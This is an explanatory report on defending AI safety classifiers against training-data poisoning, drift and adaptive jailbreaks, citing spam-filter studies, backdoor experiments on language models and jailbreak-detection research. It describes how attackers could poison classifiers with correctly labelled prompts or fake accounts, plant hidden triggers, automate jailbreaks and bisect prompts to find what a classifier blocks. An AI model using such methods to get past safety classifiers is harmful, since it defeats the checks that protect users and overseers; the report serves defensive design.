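A narrow attack is hard to see in the overall figures. Suppose 100 harmless conversations a day in the invented service mention a certain company, and a poisoned classifier flags all of them. The overall false positive rate rises only from 0.20% to 0.21%.

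Attackers can influence the training data through the prompts they submit or through false reports, such as a complaint that a correct block was a mistake. False reports are easier to reject because reviewers can check them against the conversation, but this takes time. At three minutes each, 5,000 false reports would take one reviewer 250 hours, or about 42 six-hour working days.

### Why correct labels aren't enough

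Human review stops the simplest attacks, except when reviewers make their usual errors. It gives much less protection against submitted prompts that really are harmful. The reviewer decides only whether the conversation breaks the policy, but the classifier can learn from anything else in the text that tends to accompany that label. Markov and colleagues' classifier came to treat the "#" sign as evidence of hate, though nobody had planned it and the labels may well have been right. An attacker could likewise teach a classifier a false association using correctly labeled prompts.

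In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that attack emails could make SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, unusable even if every one entered the training data correctly labelled as spam. The attack emails needed to make up only 1% of the training messages. Labelling the messages by hand would not have helped, they wrote, because the attack emails "genuinely are spam".

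Barreno's team later measured the damage in mailboxes of about 1,000 messages. SpamBayes normally classified 97% of legitimate email correctly. With 1% of the training data poisoned, that fell to 66% in one practical version of the attack and 47% in another. These percentages don't carry over to safety classifiers, because SpamBayes scored each word separately, which made it much easier to mislead than a modern language model. But Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that a small share of corrupted examples was enough to cause both kinds of error in classifiers retrained by rapid response, which trains on variations of a few new jailbreaks.

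### Attempts in practice

Email providers have dealt with false reports for years. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examines four months of votes from a large webmail provider, where spammers used hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages. These votes caused the filter to treat spam as legitimate, so the spammers could keep sending it for longer.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) described the same practice at Google. Between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large-scale attempts to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them worked. In another case, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push down its ranking in app stores.

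No AI provider has published a confirmed case of someone poisoning a safety classifier through flagged conversations. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the provider would have to notice the attack and choose to disclose it. But attackers may have had little reason to try. A new jailbreak works immediately, whereas a poisoned example has to get through selection, review and release testing, and the attacker can't easily tell whether it did.

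People do try to corrupt AI training data by other routes. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes groups that post false information online for AI companies to collect. One Reddit forum about poisoning, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, though many may only be reading. Such groups once got a false claim that President Trump had died of rabies into an AI search summary. That may not have involved training, since search summaries can draw on current web pages.

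Some organisations can already run enough accounts for a serious attempt to corrupt the training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies wanted to copy Claude's abilities, and Anthropic doesn't suggest that they tried to corrupt its safeguards.

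### Records and caps

A provider can record the account, date, channel and reviewer for each training example, along with any synthetic variants that a model wrote from it. If investigators later find that an account was hostile, engineers can remove its examples and all their variants. These records reduce users' privacy because they keep each example linked to an account. One compromise is to store a code that only investigators can trace back to the account. Investigators can't identify hostile accounts from these records alone, and a hijacked account may have years of innocent use behind it.

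Caps limit how many examples one source can contribute. Nobody has published how many an attacker would need to poison a provider's safety classifier, but researchers have tested this for language models in their initial training. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 poisoned documents reliably planted a hidden trigger at every size, while 100 did not. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, and it's unclear whether the same number would be enough for a harder aim, such as getting past a safeguard.

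This is a reason for providers to cap the number of examples from each source, rather than their share of the training data. A 1% limit, for example, would allow more examples as the dataset grew.

Reviewers at the invented service confirm 24,450 harmful conversations in a 30-day month, so an attacker who supplied 250 of them would account for about 1%. All 250 could come from one account unless the service limits how many conversations it adds to the training data from each account. With a limit of five, the attacker would need at least 50 accounts.

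Verifying 50 fake accounts could cost as little as $4. Min (2025) reported for Euronews that verification can cost as little as 8 US cents per account, according to a University of Cambridge index that tracks prices on more than 500 social media and commercial platforms. An account with an AI provider may also need a payment card, and the provider may ban it after a few harmful prompts. Still, Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. At five examples per account, that network could supply 100,000 examples, about four times the number of harmful conversations that the invented service confirms in a month.

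A provider also needs to cap the number of examples it takes from each cluster of accounts that seem to be under common control. Anthropic found signs of such control in shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical patterns of use. If each cluster could contribute at most ten examples, an attacker would need 25 clusters with no visible connection to contribute 250.

Clustering worked well against the false votes on spam. Ramachandran and colleagues identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers had probably hijacked, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. At that rate, a service with 10 million honest accounts would wrongly link 17,000 of them. Banning those users would be serious, but only limiting their training examples would matter much less. A determined attacker can also keep accounts from looking related, especially by using accounts stolen from different people.

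### The cost to honest reporters

Caps mostly affect honest people who report a lot. Suppose a security researcher discovers type B and submits 40 working examples in a month. The classifier's own flags produce only about 150 type B examples in that time, so the researcher's 40 would be valuable, but a cap of five would keep 35 of them out of the training data. The same cap would limit reports from a company whose staff share one account, or in a language that only a few people use with the system.

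Bursztein suggests reducing the weight of each additional example as an alternative to a fixed limit. One way would be to count an account's *k*th example as 1/√*k*:

| Source | Examples | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| One honest researcher | 40 | 11 |
| One hostile account | 250 | 30 |
| 50 hostile accounts, five examples each | 250 | 162 |

The researcher now has about twice as much influence as under the cap of five. But an attacker with one account also has much more influence than before, and can still gain more by spreading the examples over 50 accounts.

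A provider could instead raise the cap for researchers whose reports proved reliable when experts checked a sample. An attacker might earn that status or steal the account of someone who has it, so even trusted reporters should have some limit. The cap needs to restrict only what goes into training, so reviewers can still read reports above it, and staff can investigate them or ban the accounts involved.

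### Waiting before training

Holding new examples for two weeks gives investigators time to connect accounts and remove those accounts' examples. The delay also makes it harder for attackers to work out which of their prompts had an effect. Bursztein recommends giving people who probe a classifier as little feedback as possible, and delaying what they do get.

The delay is harmful when a real attack is spreading. In the earlier release example, if every attacker switched to type B, waiting two weeks would let through 7,700 attacks that the new version would have caught. A provider could prevent some of this harm by training immediately on examples from its own staff and established researchers, and delaying only those from unknown accounts. That works only if the trusted group has found the attack too. A two-week delay also does little to stop an attacker who prepares months ahead.

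### Testing each example's influence

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. Barreno's team later tested a larger version of it, which works like this:

1. Engineers train a small classifier on a random sample of the existing data.
2. They train another on the same sample plus the new example.
3. They compare the two on held-out messages with known labels, and repeat the comparison with other samples.
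4. They reject the example if it makes performance much worse than ordinary examples do.

Barreno and colleagues set the limit at three standard deviations below the median change. The test rejected every email from the broad attacks. When there was no attack, it also rejected about 3% of ordinary messages. The filter then classified 95% of legitimate email correctly, down from 97%, but caught 87% of spam, up from 80%, perhaps because some of the rejected emails had made it worse at recognizing spam.

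The test did badly against attacks aimed at a single future email. It rejected only 25% of the attack emails, even when the attacker knew every word of the target email. A training example that affects one narrow subject won't change the classifier's score on held-out messages that don't include that subject.

Barreno and colleagues also warned that the test might reject a user's correctly labelled examples of new spam because they look unlike earlier spam. The invented service would have this problem with type B if its held-out set contained type B conversations mislabelled as harmless.

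Testing every example also takes a lot of computing. Barreno's team found that it made training take about 100 times as long. If one retraining run takes 30 minutes, as in Anthropic's rapid-response test, checking 24,450 examples one at a time would take about 17 months. Checking them in 100 batches would take 50 hours, but a few bad examples could go unnoticed in a large batch. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that, in small models, adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it, so checking examples in isolation can miss the problem. Engineers therefore also need to test the classifier trained on the final mixture.

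### Training methods with guarantees

Testing against known attacks can't show that a defence will withstand a new one. Steinhardt and colleagues instead calculated a limit on the damage from any attack, for systems that remove outliers before training. Their measure of damage is loss, a penalty that grows as the model's answers get worse. For any setting of the model, they add

average loss on clean data + ε × loss on the worst example that passes the filter

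where ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The smallest value of this sum across all settings is the limit. Suppose that at the best setting the clean loss is 0.05, ε is 0.01 and the worst example that passes the filter has a loss of 10. The limit is then 0.15. With a stricter filter that reduces the worst loss to 2, the limit would be at most 0.07.

The limit is approximate and holds only if the dataset is large enough for performance in training to match performance on new data, and the filter does not remove clean examples that matter.

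Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an ideal filter, which knows what typical clean examples look like, and then a realistic one that has to estimate this from the poisoned data:

| Task | Filter | Poisoned examples added | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | Ideal | 30% | At most 4% |
| Photos of dogs and fish | Ideal | 30% | At most 4% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | Ideal | 3% | 23%, up from 12% |
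| Handwritten 1s and 7s | Realistic | 30% | 40% |
| Photos of dogs and fish | Realistic | 30% | 22% |

With the ideal filter, the method guaranteed error rates no higher than 7% on the digits and 10% on the photos. Text was much harder to protect because the reviews contained tens of thousands of different words, many of them irrelevant to the answer. This gave attackers more ways to get past the filter. The realistic filter still protected both image sets when the poisoned data was 5% or less, but at 30%, the attack could shift the filter itself.

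The guarantees apply only to simple models with convex losses, not to the neural networks that providers use as safety classifiers. The calculation also needs clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues intended it for comparing designs before release. A year later, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) reported attacks that defeated this kind of filtering. Even a filter that worked would risk removing the first examples of a new jailbreak from the retraining data, because they are outliers too.

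### Protecting the model that writes variants

In rapid response, a language model writes variations on jailbreaks submitted by strangers, and language models sometimes follow instructions in text they are only supposed to process. Engineers can clearly mark the user text as material to work on, use a model trained to ignore instructions inside it, and give that model no access to other data or tools. A separate check can then reject any output that isn't a recognisable variation on the original. Huang and colleagues note that nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore such instructions, so the output check is necessary even with a resistant model.

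Caps should also reflect how many variants the model writes of each example. If it writes 20, a limit of five examples per account lets each account add 100 variants to the training data.

### Canary sets and rollback

A canary set is a fixed collection of conversations, chosen and labelled by trusted staff, that users can't add to. Engineers run each new classifier on it before release. Bursztein recommends not launching a classifier that fails on such a set, and comparing each new version with the old one, for example in a shadow run.

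The set should cover many subjects separately, for example with 50 harmless conversations on each of 200 subjects, or 10,000 in total. If the poisoned classifier from the earlier example flagged all 50 that mentioned one company, engineers would notice immediately, even though the overall false positive rate had hardly changed. But this works only if they included that company in the set. Engineers can likewise include known attacks to check whether the classifier has started to miss them, but they won't find a weakness that nobody thought to test.

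If engineers discover poisoning after release, returning to the previous classifier helps only if that version is clean. If hostile examples arrived over three months and the provider retrained every month, the last three versions may all have learned from them. Engineers could use provenance records to find a version from before the attack, but restoring it would also discard three months of real improvements. They could instead remove the hostile examples and their variants, then retrain from the underlying language model, since fine-tuning the existing classifier might leave the false association in place.

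## Keeping up as attackers and users change

Even a well-trained classifier becomes less accurate after release if traffic or attacks change. Engineers call this drift, and its causes affect the classifier's performance metrics differently.

### Four kinds of drift

Harmless use changes when, for example, a new game leads thousands of people to write fictional battle plans. Attacks change when someone invents a new technique, or when attackers drop a technique that the classifier blocks in favour of one that it misses. The provider can also cause drift by rewriting its policy, or by replacing the main model, which changes the replies that the classifier reads.

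New behaviour by users and attackers changes the mix of conversations, P(X), while a new policy changes the correct label for a given conversation, P(Y | X).

Here is what each change might do to the invented service:

| Change | Flags a day | Precision | Recall | Missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,813 | 29% | 81.5% | 185 |
| A new harmless use adds 20,000 conversations, and the classifier flags 5% of them | 3,813 | 21% | 81.5% | 185 |
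| Type B grows from 100 to 1,000 attacks a day | 2,858 | 30% | 45% | 1,040 |
| Attackers switch 500 attacks from type A to type B | 2,388 | 16% | 39% | 610 |
| A new policy forbids 400 more conversations, none of them flagged | 2,813 | 29% | 58% | 585 |

Only the new harmless use causes an obvious jump in flags without letting more harm through. When type B grows tenfold, flags rise by just 45, and chance alone would move the daily total by about 50 in either direction. Precision improves slightly, while misses rise more than fivefold. As Sandoval and Topcu point out, harm that a classifier misses is recorded as passed traffic, so it doesn't change the number of blocks.

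Two changes can also cancel out in the daily number of flags. Suppose attackers switched those 500 attacks to type B in the same week that a new harmless use added 425 false flags. The service would still flag 2,813 conversations a day, but recall would have fallen to 39%. Reviewers would notice this time, because only 14% of the flags would be correct.

A fall in flags can also have several causes. Attackers may have given up or found a way around the classifier, or the provider may have changed the classifier. When Anthropic moved the boundary of Fable 5's biology classifier, flags fell sharply though what users wanted had not changed. Engineers can check for this by running the previous version in the background. If it still flags as many conversations as before while the new version flags fewer, the update caused the drop.

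### A jailbreak detector over ten months

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a fixed detector goes out of date. Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the team checked those by hand.

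The other 3,000 are simulated and based on 76 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on which ones worked. The team recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. About half the draws favoured jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate novices who use whatever is well known. The rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. The team attached a different harmful request to each jailbreak.

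A small language model was trained on the first month of data and left unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They then tried self-training:

1. Each week, the current version labelled every new prompt as a jailbreak or harmless.
2. The team added these prompts to all the earlier data and treated the labels as correct.
3. They trained a new version on the combined data and used it to label the next week's prompts.

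Over the whole test period, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks and the self-trained one missed 0.3%, both at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A detector retrained every week with correct labels for every prompt also missed 0.3%, so human labelling would not have measurably reduced missed jailbreaks.

Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Most new ones were similar enough to old ones for the detector to label them correctly, and training on them prepared it for the next small change.

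### When self-training reinforces mistakes

The method did much worse when the team gave the detector only one week of correct labels at the start. This table shows the share of jailbreaks it caught at a false positive rate of 0.3%:

| Labels used for retraining | Every week | Every month | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's own | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| Correct labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

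A detector without retraining caught 95.5%, so self-training every two months did not improve detection. At a false positive rate of 1%, even weekly self-training did worse than no retraining, catching 97.5% compared with 98.0%.

Piet and colleagues also tried to save computing power by retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about. Detection fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the fixed detector's 98.0%. Self-training on uncertain cases is risky because it uses the detector's own guesses as labels, and those guesses are least reliable there. The same cases are useful in active learning because people label them.

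Self-training can amplify a classifier's mistakes because it tends to strengthen whichever label the classifier already gives most often. The invented service's classifier would label 95% of type B attacks harmless, so a new version trained on those labels that couldn't tell the attacks apart would learn to miss them all. If the classifier had started by catching 60% of type B attacks, the same process could have raised all their scores above the threshold.

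Self-training is also harder when attacks are rare. Jailbreaks make up about 17% of the dataset, so at a false positive rate of 0.1%, only about one in 200 of the prompts labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless. In the invented service, where attacks are much rarer, the same false positive rate would make about half of the jailbreak labels wrong, so people would still need to review the flags before engineers trained on them.

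The most important limitation is that Piet and colleagues assume attackers either don't know about the detector or don't design prompts to get past it. The people who wrote these jailbreaks were trying to get past chatbots' refusals and had never faced this detector. Attackers who faced it would abandon the prompts it caught. Self-training would then lose the confident, correct examples it depends on and receive more attacks that the detector confidently labels harmless.

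The data was also fairly repetitive. The team drew each of the 76 JailbreakChat prompts about 40 times on average, so the same jailbreak often appeared with a new request. They left out attacks spread over several messages and jailbreaks written for a single request. The 0.3% miss rate is therefore close to a best case.

### Testing what a jailbreak does

Because self-training can't be relied on to find a completely new technique, Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that ignores how a prompt looks and tests its effect:

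1. It keeps only prompts that received a reply OpenAI's moderation tool judged harmful.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into that text, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model.
4. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor labels the text a jailbreak.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies. The self-trained detector did better than that on familiar attacks, but the monitor did much better on two attacks that were new to both. These attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, automatically search for text that makes a model comply.

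| Successful attacks caught | Self-trained detector | Behavioural monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

The monitor can miss a jailbreak written for one request, because the jailbreak may not work with a different request. It also flags too many harmless prompts for engineers to train on its labels automatically. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts use it to find new jailbreak techniques and then add examples of them to the detector's training data. This would suit type B well, provided the replies are recognisably harmful.

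### Estimating errors without new labels

Sandoval and Topcu's Regime-Conditional Verification checks for drift by estimating how often a classifier is wrong. It uses two probes that read the classifier's internal activations. One estimates the probability that a conversation the classifier passed should have been flagged, and the other estimates the probability that a flag is false. Both learn from examples labelled under the provider's policy.

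If the estimates are accurate, their average gives the error rate. An average miss probability of 0.0186% across the invented service's 997,187 unflagged conversations would mean about 185 misses. But the estimates may be wrong for a new attack, because the probes weren't trained on it. The alarm is triggered when the number of conversations with suspicious estimates stays above its normal level.

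The probes can also reverse classifier decisions that are probably wrong. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, this caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifier had missed. In three of the six, it also blocked more harmless items.

To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu started each run with 2,000 ordinary items, then gradually mixed in a category of harm the probes hadn't been trained on until it made up 30% of the traffic. They did this ten times for each of ten categories, and the alarm went off in all 100 runs. When it went off, the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. The alarm also produced 14 false alarms in 90 runs without an attack.

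A much simpler monitor, which compared the classifier's current scores with its earlier ones, did almost as well. It also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median of 13.4%, with no false alarms.

Neither result shows enough sensitivity for a large service. In the invented service, 11.5% of traffic would be 115,000 conversations a day, and type B accounts for 100. A monitor that processes a million conversations can detect smaller changes than these tests could with 21,000, but ordinary swings in harmless traffic could still be far larger than type B. The provider would do better to monitor narrower streams, such as biology questions or one customer's traffic, where an attack makes up a larger share.

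After an alarm, the system collects 300 labels, updates the probes and tests them on another 300. It accepts the update if recall and the false positive rate are no more than five percentage points worse than before the attack. If the update fails this test, the system can collect more labels, up to 1,200 in total, not counting the test set. This process repaired 79 of 100 episodes without fine-tuning the classifier. It used a median of 600 labels, which would take 30 hours to review at three minutes each, although a language model supplied the labels in the experiment.

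Recall rose in only 44 of the 79 episodes counted as repaired. The other 35 passed because their results were within the permitted margin. With unlimited access to the available data, 87 episodes passed. For the remaining 13, the next step would be to fine-tune the classifier, which Sandoval and Topcu tried once. Fine-tuning raised the classifier's own recall by 6.3 percentage points but usually caused too many false flags until they also updated the probe.

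In another test, one campaign followed another. After each repair, the system treated the new mix of traffic as normal. In two of the five sequences, the last campaign never set off the alarm because the baseline already contained so much attack material. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping its original baseline and comparing each week's traffic with both that baseline and the previous month's traffic.

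These tests simulated campaigns by adding categories of harm from a public dataset, such as fraud or disinformation, at a fixed pace. Nobody rewrote prompts to avoid detection, so the results show how the method handles unfamiliar material, but not how it would handle attackers who adapt to it.

### A game with attackers

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a spammer and the filter's designer. The spammer looks for the cheapest change that will get a message past the filter, and makes it if the profit is worth the cost. The designer tries to anticipate these changes instead of training only on past spam. Later research on *strategic classification* studies a similar situation, in which people change their behaviour, with some effort or expense, to get a better result from a rule an institution has set.

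The game repeats every time a provider updates a safety classifier. Suppose a jailbreak costs *c* to find and earns its owner *v* a day until the provider blocks it after *T* days. Finding one is worthwhile if

v × T > c

If a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and earns $1,000 a day, it has to work for more than ten days to make a profit. The attacker gains $7,000 if the provider blocks it after 17 days, but loses $5,000 if the provider blocks it after five.

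Faster updates help most when each one forces attackers to start another long search for a jailbreak. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an early classifier, 339 people got past it on the first of eight questions, but only four managed all eight, after an estimated average of 50 hours each. If an update teaches the classifier only the exact wording of a jailbreak, however, attackers can get past it again by changing a few words.

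Automation also makes new attacks easier to develop. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The same approach can work on prompts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers built a system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which works for many different requests.

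A provider can also pay people to report jailbreaks instead of selling them. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company's bug bounty offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak in May 2025 and up to $45,000 by the time of the report. More than 100 hackers took part in an average month, and Anthropic can train on their failed attempts as well as their successful ones. The company also monitors black markets, because people who can sell a jailbreak for more than the bounty have less reason to report it.

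### Blocking at once or waiting

Blocking a prompt immediately prevents harm but also helps attackers learn what triggers the classifier. Suppose one of ten phrases in a prompt triggers the classifier. An attacker can remove half the phrases, resend the prompt, and keep narrowing the search based on whether it is blocked. This finds the phrase in about four tries, which may take only a few minutes.

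If the provider instead banned the account a week later, the attacker wouldn't know which prompt had caused the ban. Four tries could take a month and use up four accounts. But the attacker would have received a week of replies before each ban.

Feedback seems to have helped participants in Anthropic's public challenge, where an automated grader scored each answer. On one question, even the successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of grading. Real attackers don't have that grader, but an expert could judge the answers in a similar way.

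Whether a provider should block immediately or wait depends on how quickly a reply can cause harm. Instructions for a nerve agent may be dangerous as soon as someone reads them, so the provider should block them immediately. A romance scam takes weeks and many messages, so the provider might wait a day or two to identify linked accounts and ban them together, as long as it can protect the likely victims in the meantime.

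Honesty towards ordinary users also matters. Anthropic tells users when Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier has switched them to a weaker model. An attacker can learn from this notice that the prompt failed, but without it, an honest programmer wouldn't know why the answer was worse.

### The cost of a slow response

Suppose the invented service takes seven days to notice type B and another ten to release a better classifier. It misses 95 of the 100 type B attacks it gets each day, so 1,615 get through in those 17 days. The delay accounts for 935 of them, because the new version in the earlier release example catches only 60% of type B and would have missed the rest even if it had been running from the start.

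In May 2025, Anthropic gave a range of 1 to 10 days, so ten days is the slow end. With one day instead of ten, the service would need eight days in total and would miss 760 attacks, most of them before anyone noticed type B.

The number of missed attacks rises quickly if a jailbreak spreads. If a classifier missed 95 attacks on the first day and the daily number doubled every five days, about 6,100 attacks would get through in 17 days. Responding five days sooner would prevent more than half of them.

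In the same May 2025 report, Anthropic predicted that highly effective universal jailbreaks for the weapons-related uses its classifiers block would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. That is at most about 37 to 73 days a year, which would allow four to seven jailbreaks if each took ten days to close, or 37 to 73 if each took one day. The prediction doesn't cover jailbreaks that attackers keep private.

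Later tests are encouraging. Cunningham et al. reported in January 2026 that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's newest system. The US think tank CNAS (2026) describes this as a first for the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says nobody had found a universal jailbreak of that model by June 30, three weeks after its launch.

However, people disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after launch, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak. The government testers' universal jailbreak is clearer evidence that skilled people can still produce one, but they reported it to Anthropic, so it may never have been publicly available.

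There is less evidence on response times. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way to get it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. On June 30, it announced a retrained classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also produces more false flags during routine coding.

That is 18 days, well above the 1-to-10-day range, but the period also included work with the government to review the report and lift the controls. Anthropic doesn't say when the classifier was ready. It says the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do.

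*Anthropic* (2026), from the Greek technology news site iGuRu.gr, reports that a researcher told Anthropic about two working jailbreaks and that the company marked them "resolved". Months later, the researcher retried one and found that the same prompts still worked. This is one person's claim, but a provider can easily guard against the problem by rerunning every closed jailbreak after each release and whenever the main model changes.

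### Setting a schedule

Frequent retraining limits how far a classifier can fall behind, but each release takes work and may introduce new mistakes. Suppose daily misses grow by *g* every day until a release brings them back to their starting level. With *T* days between releases, the average number of extra misses a day is *gT*/2. If a release costs as much as *K* missed attacks, it adds *K*/*T* a day. The total is lowest when

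T = √(2K / g)

If daily misses grow by 5 each day and the burden of a release equals that of 500 misses, the best retraining interval is about 14 days. Retraining every 7 or 28 days would raise the combined burden of misses and releases by only about a quarter, so the interval doesn't need to be exact. If drift became four times as fast, the best interval would halve to a week.

Piet and colleagues' results also suggest that routine retraining can be infrequent when the labels are good, though the attackers in their data weren't adapting to the detector. With correct labels, a detector retrained every two months caught almost as many jailbreaks as one retrained every week. Even self-training worked as well monthly as weekly in the final month of the data, if it had begun with a full month of correct labels.

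A reasonable plan would be to retrain fully every month and make emergency updates when a serious new attack appears. Emergency updates can be narrow, using the rapid-response method, and the next full retraining can combine their data with the rest. This also keeps routine and emergency releases from delaying each other.

### Setting alarms

Audit samples are a better basis for an alarm than the total number of flags, because they include misses. In the earlier audit, reviewers found about 13 misses a day among 1,000 conversations from the offline monitor's top 1%. If type B grew tenfold, they would find about 73 a day, provided that the monitor recognised type B as well as it recognised type A. The same growth would raise the total number of flags by only 1.6%.

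Smaller changes take longer to distinguish from chance. One way to detect them is to keep a running total. Each day, staff subtract 16 from the number of misses found and add the result to the total, resetting it to zero if it becomes negative. An alarm goes off when the total reaches 15.

With the usual 13 misses a day, the total keeps returning to zero, and chance should cause a false alarm less than once a year. If type B doubled, reviewers would find about 20 misses a day. The total would grow by about four a day, and the alarm would usually go off within about five days. If the alarm also went off whenever the monitor changed or new reviewers arrived, staff would need to recalculate the usual level.

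Different warnings call for different first steps:

| Warning | Possible cause | First step |
|---|---|---|
| More flags and lower precision | New harmless use | Label a random sample of the new flags |
| More misses in the audit | New or adapted attack | Search for similar conversations and label them |
| Sudden fall in one type of attack | Attackers have switched or left | Check unflagged conversations from the same accounts |
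| A closed jailbreak works again | Forgetting, or a new main model | Compare the current classifier with the previous version |

Only some new jailbreaks justify an emergency release. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, based on how much more a technique lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily someone could find it. The combined score gives a level from 0 to 4, which staff can raise but not lower.

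A jailbreak can become less serious over time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but it would rate zero today because every security scanner can find the flaw.

Anthropic plans to begin temporary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. A smaller provider could at least decide in advance who can approve an emergency update outside working hours, and which feature that person may switch off if the update isn't ready.
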